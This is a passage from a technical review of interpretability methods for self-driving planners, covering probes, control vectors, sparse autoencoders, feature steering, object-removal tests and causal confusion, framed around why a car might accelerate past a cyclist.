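*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) is a clear example in self-driving of going from reading a network's internal state to controlling it. It studies three networks that forecast how road users will move. Their inputs are past positions, speeds and other motion data from a tracker, along with a map and the state of the traffic lights, but not camera images.

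The researchers trained probes for speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user. The speed probe classified movement as low (below 25 km/h), moderate, high (above 50 km/h) or backwards. For one network, RedMotion, it was right 94.5% of the time on data from Waymo and 75.3% on data from Argoverse 2, another public collection of recorded drives. Always answering "low" would have been right about 62% of the time on Waymo and 53% on Argoverse 2. The probes for type of road user did best. The speed result shows that the network keeps speed in an easily readable form, though it's no surprise that a probe can find it, since the networks receive past speed as an input.

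They then built what they call control vectors. To get one for speed, they took activations from fast and slow road users, subtracted one from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences, *V*. During a forecast they added a multiple of it to the activations:

*H*′ = *H* + τ*V*

The number τ sets the strength. With the best version of the speed vector, setting τ to −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50%, and for changes within ±50%, the correlation between τ and the change in speed was 0.993. So speed can be read from this direction, and changing it also changes the forecast predictably.

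The vectors for speed, acceleration and type of road user nearly coincide, and only the direction vector is clearly different. The road-user vector, which runs from pedestrian to vehicle, is only 10.9 degrees from the speed vector and 6.8 degrees from the acceleration vector. The cosine of 10.9 degrees is 0.98, so adding the road-user vector is almost the same as adding the speed vector. Taş and Wagner expected this, since vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. But if adding the road-user vector makes the network forecast faster motion, nobody can tell whether the network is responding to the type of road user or to the speed that usually goes with it.

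A cyclist vector could have the same flaw. Cyclists are slower than cars and tend to ride near the kerb, so a vector built by subtracting cars from cyclists would also include "slow" and "near the kerb". To avoid this, the investigator would need to compare cyclists with other road users in the same place and at the same speed.

The choice of examples matters too. When Taş and Wagner built the speed vector from moderate and high speeds instead of low and high ones, the correlation fell from 0.993 to 0.355. Control vectors can also have side effects. When they applied a strong right-turn vector to a car that was turning left, the model forecast that the car would stand still, perhaps because the vector had cancelled out the left turn in the car's recorded past.

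### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Someone using a probe or a control vector has to decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It rewrites the activations as a few active features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. Individual neurons often have several, because networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. For example, one neuron might respond to cyclists, wet roads and brake lights.

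The version that Gagvani and colleagues use has two steps:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*_enc *x*, *k*))

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z*

Here *x* is the activation vector after centring and rescaling. The matrix *W*_enc calculates a value for every feature, TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any remaining negative values with zero. The resulting list of feature values is *z*, which *W*_dec uses to rebuild the activations as *x̂*. Each column of *W*_dec is one feature's direction, so *x̂* is a sum of at most *k* directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

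Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (penalty for features that are never active)

up to some scaling. Nothing in this formula mentions driving or guarantees that a feature will match something a person would recognise. If feature 12 is high whenever a cyclist is ahead and zero otherwise, it's a candidate for a cyclist feature, but a person has to discover that afterwards by looking at the scenes that activate it.

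The reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors can matter a lot. In one of Grant and colleagues' robot experiments, a sparse autoencoder that worked on averaged activations explained more than 95% of their variance, but running the robot on the reconstructed activations cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. An investigator should therefore check that the planner still drives normally on *x̂* before changing any features.

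### Features in a planner's final query

Gagvani and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a small planner they had built. The planner takes one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route command (straight, left or right). It combines these in a vector of 384 numbers called the query, which starts with only the car's motion and the route command, then takes in information from the image over four stages. From the final query, the planner generates 50 candidate trajectories and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. Any effect of the cyclist on the trajectory has to pass through the query, so it is a good place to look for a representation of the cyclist.

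The researchers' sparse autoencoder had 384 features, with at most 24 active at once. They grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes and got four groups: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command with 98.3% accuracy, although neither the autoencoder nor the grouping used the command as a label.

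This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the command is one of the inputs that the query starts from. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right, which implies that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often. The result shows that the features preserve something the planner had been given, but not that they preserve anything about the road ahead.

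A separate test measured how much the features depend on the image. The researchers ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three route commands and with two versions of the car's recent motion, one standing still and one moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance of the features among the inputs:

| Source of the variation | Share of feature variance |
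|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Car's recent motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route command and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Combinations that include the image | 18.5% |

So the image is involved in about a third of the variance, and the features aren't just copies of the other two inputs. But the 14.3% doesn't measure how much the image contributes to the choice of speed. It depends on what the researchers varied, and they switched between standing still and moving, which is a big change. The image's share would probably have been larger if they had compared 5 metres per second with 6. A feature can also vary a lot and barely affect the trajectory.

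To find out which features respond to particular objects, Gagvani and colleagues edited the images and kept the other inputs fixed. They started with 1,000 scenes and had software propose a suitable edit for each, which gave 615 edited images. The main analysis used 193 traffic lights changed from green to red, 95 changed from red to green, 46 added stop signs and 145 added pedestrians. In one scene, turning the light red strongly shifted a few features and changed the plan from continuing to drive to stopping completely.

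None of the edits involved cyclists, because the software could only propose changes to traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The grouping step might also have missed a cyclist feature, because it left out the 125 features that were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, and a cyclist feature could well be that rare. On Waymo's test set, which uses scores from human raters, the planner scored highest of three planners in pedestrian scenes and lowest in cyclist scenes. The differences were small (7.57 in cyclist scenes, against 7.61 and 7.64 for the other two planners), but they suggest that results for pedestrians may not hold for cyclists.

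### Steering the planner's braking

Steering means raising or lowering an internal feature by hand to see how the output changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated robot arm. They picked out neurons linked to words such as "fast" and "slow". The arm moved 28% further on average when they raised the "fast" neurons than when they raised the "slow" ones. They note that finding such neurons doesn't prove that the neurons cause the behaviour, which is why the intervention was needed.

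For their driving model, Gagvani and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

*z*ᵢ′ = max(0, *z*ᵢ + α*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is a typical amount of variation for feature *i*, and α was 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. They turned the changed features back into a query, had the planner produce a trajectory from it, and measured the average braking. They tested each feature in the 64 scenes where it was most active. The best feature for braking, number 137, raised average braking by 0.715 standard deviations at α = 2 and had a consistent effect in all 64 scenes.

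Feature 137 belongs to the group for fast, straight driving, so someone who labelled it from the scenes that activate it might have expected it to speed the car up. Across all features, those that tend to be active when the car brakes also tended to cause braking when raised, but the correlation was only 0.434. For path curvature, the correlation was −0.289, so features active on tighter curves tended, if anything, to straighten the path when raised.

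The most relevant comparison is between editing the image and steering the features. If a feature rises when a traffic light turns red, raising it by hand should make the car brake. For the features that responded most to red lights, new stop signs and new pedestrians, the two effects matched in direction in 61% of cases, and the correlation between their sizes was 0.172. Guessing would give a match about half the time, and the correlation means that one effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues describe the link as positive but moderate, though "weak" would be fairer. They acknowledge that some features that respond to the image do not carry over cleanly into braking.

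The link may be even weaker than it appears from those figures. The comparison averages only over successful edits, and the paper's examples of failures include a clearly visible stop sign that barely shortened the planned path. If the average left out such cases, it excluded some evidence that the features don't control braking. Some of the other failures were bad edits, such as one where adding a stop sign made parked cars disappear.

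The researchers measured acceleration as well as braking, but their list of the best feature for each output doesn't include one for acceleration. To find out what the cyclist contributed to a car's acceleration, an investigator would also want to lower the cyclist feature to its level on an empty road. The researchers only raised features, and they warn against assuming that lowering one would have the opposite effect.

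### Linking features to the score of each trajectory

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for features at a later stage. They worked with two published planners, mainly GTRS, which scores a large set of candidate trajectories. GTRS has separate outputs for criteria such as progress, collisions, staying in the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. The sparse autoencoder sits just before these outputs, where the planner has a separate activation vector for each candidate.

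This arrangement suits the contrastive question because an investigator can compare the feature values behind the candidate that accelerates past the cyclist and the one that holds its speed, then see which score made the difference. If the accelerating candidate won on progress and the cyclist feature barely lowered its collision score, that would be a specific, testable explanation of the decision.

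To measure how a feature *i* affects an output *f*, Motzkus and Bernhard start with attribution patching, which is fast but approximate:

attribution = (∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ) × (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*ᵢ)

where *z̄*ᵢ is the feature's average value over the dataset. The gradient estimates how much *f* changes per unit of the feature, and the second factor is how far the feature is from its average. For the features with the largest results they then use activation patching, which actually replaces the feature's value and runs the scoring again:

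effect = average of | *f*(*z*) − *f*(*z* with *z*ᵢ set to *z̄*ᵢ) |

Suppose a cyclist feature has a value of 2.0 in this scene and an average of 0.2, and the gradient of the accelerating candidate's score with respect to that feature is −0.1. Attribution patching estimates the feature's effect as −0.1 × 1.8 = −0.18. Activation patching sets the feature to 0.2, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.86, so the true effect is −0.16. The two results are close, but they would differ more if the effect had levelled off, as in the saturation example for heat maps.

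The vertical bars in the second formula remove the sign, so an investigator who wants a signed effect would leave them out. The feature's value in the same image with the cyclist removed would be a more natural baseline than the dataset average, which represents a scene with an average amount of cyclist and doesn't correspond to any real road.

Patching showed that features for a car ahead affected all of GTRS's outputs, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, in which cars stopped close ahead often appear near traffic lights. As a check, they repeated the analysis for trajectories that would probably hit the car ahead. The same features then influenced the collision outputs much more strongly, as they should in a planner that uses them to avoid crashes.

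### From a feature back to the image

To see what a feature responds to, Motzkus and Bernhard trace it back to the camera image. They begin with the score of the selected trajectory and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

*R*ᵢ = [*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*w*ⱼ] × *R*_out

*R*_out is the relevance arriving from the layer above, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of input *i*. At the sparse autoencoder, the method sets the relevance of every feature except one to zero, then continues propagating the remaining relevance back to the image. The result is a signed heat map for one feature and one trajectory.

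This distinguishes features that are active from features that are used. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the selected trajectory, which went straight on. Two other features marked the car ahead at two different moments. If a cyclist feature were active but had hardly any relevance for the accelerating trajectory, that would suggest that the network had detected the cyclist but that this had made little difference to the trajectory's score.

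The maps can mislead in some of the same ways as ordinary heat maps. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that a feature may represent lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image, or may depend on the car's own motion rather than the image. GTRS's convolutional layers also tend to produce high values in the middle of the image, where a cyclist straight ahead would appear, and these values can hide the real pattern.

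### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then changed GTRS's driving by setting three features to zero in every scene. They chose one because it seemed to harm several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. The table compares the planner before and after this change on a 0-to-1 scale where higher is better. Both versions ran with the sparse autoencoder in place.

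| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Adding the sparse autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the improvement over the original planner is about 0.07, not 0.10.

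The changes are large for three features out of 256, and they show that these features help determine how far the car goes, but not what the features mean. A car that makes less progress will usually hit fewer things, so many ways of making GTRS more cautious might produce a similar table. The paper doesn't report the obvious comparison, setting three other features to zero, or identify what in the scene the original three respond to. An investigator who found that suppressing them stopped a car from accelerating would still not know whether they were related to the cyclist.

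The features that Motzkus and Bernhard describe cover cars ahead, junctions, lane markings and straight roads, but none is specific to cyclists or pedestrians. This may be partly due to the data, which the researchers found repetitive enough that larger sparse autoencoders risked memorising particular scenes.

### What changes inside Alpamayo when an object disappears

Panda and colleagues did include bicycles, 28 of them among the 3,062 objects they removed from images. Besides measuring the trajectory, they followed each removal through Alpamayo's three parts: a vision encoder, a language model with 36 layers, and a trajectory module. At each layer they compared the activations for the original image, *h*, with those for the edited image, *h*′:

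δ = 1 − (*h* · *h*′) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*h*′‖)

This is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge.

In the vision encoder, δ at the object's position was around 10⁻⁷ and negative for every class. An exact δ can't be negative, and 10⁻⁷ is about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Comparing two nearly identical vectors would give such values, but it would be very odd for the vectors to be nearly identical where a bus has turned into road. Panda and colleagues take the minus sign to mean that the repainted area is more uniform than the original, but the values may come from a measurement fault, so the vision encoder results are probably best left aside.

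In the language model, δ at the object's position stayed flat until layer 15. By the last layer it had risen to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but it stayed near zero for bicycles. This doesn't show that Alpamayo fails to register bicycles, because δ also stayed near zero for cars, and a model that didn't register cars could hardly drive. The language model receives each camera image as only 180 patches, so a distant bicycle may fill a small part of one. The edits also probably left the rider in place.

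Panda and colleagues also tested whether the model's activations pointed towards the word for the object, such as "bus". Removing the object changed the probability of that word by only about 0.00001, and "bus" became slightly more likely when the bus was removed. They conclude that the model doesn't represent the type of object as a word at any layer. It could still represent it in another form, which a probe might find.

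The language model passes its result to the trajectory module, and Panda and colleagues measured δ at the last position before this handoff. The median was only 0.0002. They divided the removals into four patterns according to whether δ at the handoff and the change in the trajectory's error were each above or below their medians.

| Pattern | Change at the handoff | Change in error | Share of removals |
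|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | larger | larger | 33.0% |
| Transparent | smaller | smaller | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | larger | smaller | 16.9% |
| Silent | smaller | larger | 16.9% |

The silent removals are the most interesting because the output changed even though they left almost no trace at the handoff. In one, the trajectory moved by 1.18 metres on average. Panda and colleagues conclude that some influence reaches the trajectory module by another path. If so, an investigator who looked for the cyclist only at the handoff could miss the cyclist's effect entirely.

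There are reasons to be careful with the 16.9%. If the handoff and the output were unrelated, splitting both at the median would put 25% in each pattern, so the handoff does help predict which removals matter, but not very reliably. The error is also an imperfect measure of change, because it is the distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the model's trajectories. A trajectory that moved from one side of that path to the other could have the same error as before. Alpamayo's runs also vary randomly, so a removal with no real effect could count as silent if chance altered the error by more than the median.

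Panda and colleagues also report that the trajectory module amplifies the differences it receives, by factors that average between 115 and 180 for the different classes of object and exceed 1,000 in some silent cases. These factors may provide little evidence about the module itself, because they are ratios with tiny denominators, and dividing almost anything by 0.0001 gives a large result.

The main limitation, which the authors acknowledge, is that their measures show what changes between two runs, but not why it changes or which computations are responsible for the new trajectory. A large δ for a bus may be a side effect that the trajectory module never uses, just as a probe can detect information that the planner doesn't use.

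### What a demonstration for a cyclist would need

An investigator could combine these methods in a single experiment, starting with pairs of images, one with the cyclist and one without, that cover different roads, distances and clothing. A second set would replace the cyclist with something of similar size in the same place, such as a pedestrian or a bollard. A feature that responds equally to the cyclist and the replacements represents an obstacle near the kerb, not a cyclist.

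A supposed cyclist feature might actually represent "something two metres to the right". When Grant and colleagues replayed recorded activations in a real robot arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old place in all 50 trials. The activations that seemed to represent "pick up this block" were tied to a location. The investigator should therefore take particular care to check that the cyclist feature stays active when the cyclist moves, and that it falls when the cyclist is gone and something else is in that spot.

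The last step is to copy the feature's value from one image of a pair to the other. In the earlier example with the free oncoming lane, the car accelerated at 1.2 metres per second squared with the cyclist and 0.8 without. The invented results below add two runs with a copied value.

| Image | Value of the cyclist feature | Planned acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| With the cyclist | unchanged | 1.2 |
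| Without the cyclist | unchanged | 0.8 |
| With the cyclist | copied from the image without | 0.9 |
| Without the cyclist | copied from the image with | 1.1 |

Removing the cyclist from the image lowers the acceleration by 0.4, and removing only the feature's response to the cyclist lowers it by 0.3. Adding that response to the empty road raises the acceleration by 0.3. The feature therefore accounts for about three quarters of the cyclist's effect, and the rest affects the trajectory some other way. If copying other features whose values changed by similar amounts had little effect, this would be strong evidence that the car sped up because its network represented a cyclist it could overtake.

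Several features may represent the same object, as GTRS's overlapping features for a car ahead did. Changing one might do nothing if the others carry the same information, and the investigator would then have to copy the whole group together. For a model that generates random trajectories, each row of the table would need many runs.

None of the driving studies described here has done this for a cyclist. Taş and Wagner changed the type of road user from pedestrian to vehicle, in a network that works on tracked motion. Gagvani and colleagues come closest. They edited pedestrians into images and steered the features that responded, but they raised each feature by a set amount in the scenes where it was already most active, rather than copying its value between the two images of a pair. Panda and colleagues already have the image pairs for 28 bicycles. They would need to remove the riders too,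 and then copy activations between the paired runs to see whether the planned speed changes accordingly.

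## Causes that are not in the visible scene

Heat maps, object removal and copying features between two images all leave the planner's other inputs unchanged. If the car accelerated because it was already accelerating, or because of its route, these methods hold the real cause fixed and can only divide the remaining influence on the decision among parts of the image.

### How the image gets the credit

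Suppose a planner sets the speed two seconds ahead by an invented rule:

*v* = *u* + 1.4*r* + 0.1*c*

Here *u* is the car's current speed, *r* is the acceleration in the record of its recent motion, and *c* is 1 if the camera image contains a cyclist. With *u* = 8.3, *r* = 1 and *c* = 1, the planned speed is 9.8 metres per second, an increase of 1.5. Of that increase, 1.4 comes from continuing to accelerate as before.

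An integrated gradients map of the image keeps *u* and *r* at their real values. Measured against an image without the cyclist, its pixel values add up to 0.1, all of it on the cyclist. That figure is correct, but most software then scales the map so that the strongest region gets the brightest colour, which makes the cyclist look like the whole explanation. Attention weights always add up to 1, and a ranking of objects always has a first place, so both methods assign importance to something in the image even if the image made no difference. Printing the unscaled total beside the map is an easy safeguard, because readers who can compare 0.1 with a planned gain of 1.5 will know to look for causes outside the image.

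### A brake light and a car that stayed put

A network that learns by copying human drivers can learn to rely on something that accompanies their actions in the recordings but isn't the reason for them. Researchers call this causal confusion. In the standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a camera films the dashboard as well as the road, and a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on. When it drives by itself, it doesn't brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking.

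This example was an illustration, though people sometimes retell it as an experiment. De Haan and colleagues tested simple control tasks and Atari games, in which they gave the network its teacher's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the network with the number predicted the teacher's moves on unseen recordings better than the one without it, but played worse. They also reprint results from a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38, with a wide spread in both).

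A heat map would probably have marked the dashboard light, since the light was in the image. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem in the CARLA driving simulator whose cause was not in the image. The network received a camera image, a route command and the car's speed. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped from one moment to the next, because it is waiting at a red light or behind another car. The network learned to associate zero speed with no throttle, so after stopping it sometimes never set off again. The paper calls this the inertia problem.

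More training data made the problem worse. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, the network trained on 10 hours of driving ran out of time in 4% of episodes, while the one trained on 100 hours did so in 42%. Not every timeout means the car stalled, but the number of cars that stood still for at least eight seconds before the timeout also rose with the amount of data. The extra hours apparently contained a lot more waiting but little additional variety.

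As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the image layers to predict the car's speed as well, so that the network would depend less on the speed input. The success rate in the same unfamiliar conditions rose from 66% to 90% with no traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still stalled. The remedy also makes heat maps harder to interpret. If the image layers learn to estimate the car's speed from, say, the free space ahead, a patch of road may appear bright because the network used it to estimate speed.

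### Planning with blank cameras

Motion data and a route command, without any view of the road, were enough for a good score in open-loop tests on nuScenes. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Ego-MLP on the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and route command, with no camera input. Its planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from where the human driver went. VAD and UniAD, two camera-based planners, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they also received the car's motion data, and 1.25 and 1.03 metres when they didn't.

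One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. Another is that the usual scores did not count plans that crossed the road's edge, which Ego-MLP's did in 2.93% of cases and UniAD's in 1.59%.

Li and colleagues then disturbed VAD's inputs one at a time.

| Change to VAD's input | Average error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 |
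| All camera images blank | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Speed input halved | 3.19 | 1.71 |
| Speed input multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| Speed input set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 |

The first two rows show that VAD's plans hardly got worse on average with blank cameras, even though it detected nothing. The collision rate did rise by about two thirds, so the cameras mattered in the few scenes where something was in the way. The other rows are weaker evidence than they look. A car really travelling at half the speed could not cover the same distance, so even a perfect planner would produce a much shorter trajectory and a large "error". Planned acceleration would be a more informative measure because it doesn't shrink automatically with the speed input.

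### What newer models have done about it

Researchers have since tried to remove this dependence during training, and to design tests that a planner can't pass by copying the car's speed. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two planners, PlanTF and PLUTO, whose training hides the car's own state or removes the vehicle in front so that the network can't rely on them. It also mentions newer benchmarks, including Bench2Drive, which runs the planner in a simulation where its actions affect what happens next. *CausalVAD* (2026) changes the training procedure to weaken accidental correlations, then checks the planner by adding noise to its speed input. That check has the same weakness as the lower rows of the table, because even a planner that uses speed correctly should respond somewhat to a false one.

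*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge for end-to-end driving. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough recent evidence in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of the model in Panda and colleagues' object-removal study, and compared its normal plan with its plan after removing one input. On 120 recorded clips, removing the history of the car's own motion shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about 12 on 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and crowds of pedestrians. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement.

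The factor of ten may be an overestimate, since a model with no motion history has to estimate the car's speed, and an error in that estimate shifts every later position. Cercola and colleagues also report that in 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) and not with the distance to the object (0.009). But most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, which required no braking.

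Their matched simulations avoid both problems by rendering the same road with and without a stationary obstacle in the lane while keeping the motion history identical. A simple probe on the model's visual activations distinguished the two versions almost perfectly, yet 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into the obstacle. In a second simulator, where the model replanned as it approached, the car ahead stopped in 24 scenes that required braking. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with runs where that car drove on, but hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes.

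Alpamayo could have braked harder. It generates a trajectory by refining random noise in small steps, and at each step the researchers added a push away from trajectories that went beyond a safe stopping point. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and collisions fell from 13 to none. So the network registered the obstacle and was able to stop for it, but the obstacle had too little influence on the speed. If the same is true of a cyclist, a probe would find the cyclist and the car would accelerate anyway. However, these tests used stationary obstacles in the car's own lane, and a moving cyclist near the kerb might affect the plan more or less.

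Leaving out the speed input does not easily solve the problem. VaVAM, a model that plans from video and gets no separate speed input, collided in the same scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo, and left the road in most runs. It also seems to infer the car's speed from the video. When Cercola and colleagues fed it one frame repeated, as if the car were standing still, its planned trajectories became too short to reach the obstacle.

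General vision-language models do not seem to check a speed they are given against the images. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which such models sorted the car's speed into classes, sometimes with a hint stating the current speed. Correct hints improved their scores, but false hints pushed the scores below those of random answers, as would happen if the models followed the hint and disregarded the images.

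### Has the car learned that cyclists mean "speed up"?

A planner trained on human driving data could easily learn to accelerate near cyclists. A driver who comes up behind a cyclist usually hangs back until the oncoming lane is clear, then pulls out and speeds up. In the recordings, the car is therefore often speeding up when a cyclist is close and slightly to the right. The driver sped up because the lane was clear, and being close to the cyclist resulted from the decision to overtake, much as a brake light on the dashboard results from braking.

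A planner that learned only the link would behave well when it got close to cyclists for the same reason human drivers do, but would fail when it got close for another reason, perhaps because the cyclist slowed down or joined from a side street.

This is a hypothesis, since none of the studies described here measured the link between cyclists and rising speed, either in recordings or in a planner. The simulated driver that Codevilla and colleagues copied never overtakes, so their networks could not have learned the link. The effect may also be small, because city recordings contain many cars moving slowly behind a cyclist while traffic comes the other way, and a network would learn the opposite from those examples. Someone with access to the training data could count how often the driver sped up when a cyclist was within 10 metres and the oncoming lane was occupied.

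Keeping the cyclist and filling the oncoming lane could expose the problem, but deleting the cyclist would not. In the earlier example with the free lane, the cyclist raised the planned acceleration from 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second squared, and a planner that had learned only the link between cyclists and acceleration could give the same two numbers. When the oncoming lane was filled, the planner in that example dropped to −0.6, whereas one that had learned only the link might still give 1.1. The cyclist is a cause of the acceleration in both planners, but only the first also responds to whether the oncoming lane is free, which is what made overtaking safe.

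### Changing what the camera can't show

To find out whether the cause was outside the scene, the investigator keeps the images fixed and changes the other inputs, one at a time and then in combination. Gagvani and colleagues did this with the route and the motion record.

The replacement values must suit the question. Setting the speed to zero tests what the planner would do in a parked car, which is seldom of interest. To test whether the car was simply continuing to accelerate, a better baseline is a record of the car holding its current speed for the past few seconds. It also helps to change one part of the record at a time. When Cercola and colleagues removed the turning from Alpamayo's motion history but kept the speed, the plan shifted much less along the road than when they removed the whole history, which suggests that speed was the part that mattered.

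Suppose the investigator tests both motion records with and without the cyclist and gets these invented accelerations, in metres per second squared.

| | Record shows steady speed | Record shows the car accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cyclist | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| With the cyclist | 0.1 | 1.3 |

In the original data, the car was already accelerating, and a removal test attributes 0.4 of the acceleration to the cyclist. If the motion record is steady instead, the cyclist has no effect. The planner seems to be finishing an overtake it had already begun. Including the motion record in the attribution shows this. The acceleration is 1.2 higher than it would be with a steady record and no cyclist, and the Shapley values are 1.0 for the record and 0.2 for the cyclist.

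The question then becomes what made the car start accelerating. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark that labels objects by whether they shape the car's behaviour, distinguishes objects that sustain a manoeuvre, such as a vehicle the car is following, from objects that only trigger it, such as a green light the car has just passed. Removing a triggering object from the latest moment changes nothing, even though the manoeuvre would never have begun without it. For a cyclist, the investigator should go back to the first plan in which the speed rose and run the removal test there.

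In a model that takes video, past frames also reveal the car's speed, so they need the same treatment as the motion record. If the record shows a steady speed but the frames come from an accelerating car, the planner receives two conflicting speeds. The cleanest way to avoid this is to render the whole approach again in a simulator at a steady speed. If only recordings are available, the investigator can change the record and the frames separately to see which one the plan depends on.

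The route's effect is easier to test, since the route is often one of three commands. If the planned acceleration drops when "straight on" is changed to "turn right", the car was speeding up partly because it had no turn to make. A planner that receives a full navigation route might also respond to a speed limit stored in the map, which no camera image would show.

### Planting a cause on purpose

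All of these tests assume that the attribution method works, but nobody knows the correct attribution for a real planner's decision. Researchers therefore train a network with a planted cause and check whether the method finds it. This tests whether the attribution map contains what it should, while scrambling the network's weights can only show that the map depends on what the network learned.

Most tests of explanations against a known cause come from outside driving. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a classifier trained on birds that were always in front of sky and dogs that were always in front of bamboo. Given only a background, it chose the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The study compared attribution maps with this known cause and asked people to judge the model using the maps. Their ratings of the flawed model varied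 widely, and the study warns that people may not decide reliably even when a map reveals the flaw. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a similar protocol for text, which plants words and checks whether each explanation method ranks them first.

Finding the cause is harder for an investigator who doesn't already suspect the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) studies this case with medical images in which a small tag reveals the answer. It compares three conditions: a normal model given images with the tag, a flawed model given images without it, and the flawed model given images with it. The first condition shows whether an explanation method raises false alarms. The second is closest to an accident investigation, because the image may not contain what the network learned to rely on.

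In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and it then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not mark the patch in a test image that had none, but a method that traced the prediction back to the most influential training images did find it. A planner could fail in the same way if it had learned to slow down only for cyclists in high-visibility jackets. If it accelerated past a cyclist in a dark coat, no attribution map of that image could show the missing jacket.

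In the driving example, Guo and colleagues wrote a simple artificial planner and deliberately made it brake for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. They removed objects one at a time from 400 artificial scenes and flagged those whose removal changed the plan substantially. This caught 92% of the planted dependencies, but only 34% of the flagged objects matched one. The rest were mostly vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for.

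Removal worked well here as an attribution method, since the planner did depend on nearly everything that removal flagged. But it couldn't separate good reasons from bad ones. Guo and colleagues therefore added a check, based on position, speed and type of object, of whether the object could physically affect the car. With this check and a test of how stable each object's effect was across weather conditions, 95% of the flagged objects were planted ones, and the method still caught 89% of all the planted objects.

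That check would not help with the cyclist. It protects any object that could plausibly matter, which a cyclist just ahead of the car always could, so the method would never flag a planner that speeds up near cyclists out of habit. It also examines only objects, so it would miss a car that copies its own speed. Another reason the planted habits were easy cases is that the planner was a short program, not a trained network.

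Researchers could test an attribution method by training two small planners on simulated drives, one with a visible cause for speeding up and one with a cause outside the visible scene. In the first planner's drives, the car speeds up whenever a cyclist is close, regardless of oncoming traffic. In the second planner's drives, just as many cyclists are in view, but the car speeds up only if it was already accelerating. A sound method should attribute the speed increase mostly to the cyclist in the first planner and mostly to the record of the car's motion in the second.

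## Explanations in words and whether they match the cause

A passenger who asks why the car sped up would probably rather hear a sentence than study a heat map. A sentence can also name causes that no camera image contains, such as the route. But a sentence like "Speeding up to pass the cyclist" contains two claims. The first, that the car is speeding up, can be checked from its trajectory. The second, that it is doing so to pass the cyclist, has to be tested with an experiment, such as rerunning the planner without the cyclist. Most published scores for driving explanations cover only the first claim, or compare the second with what a person would have written.

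### Words tied to the controller's attention

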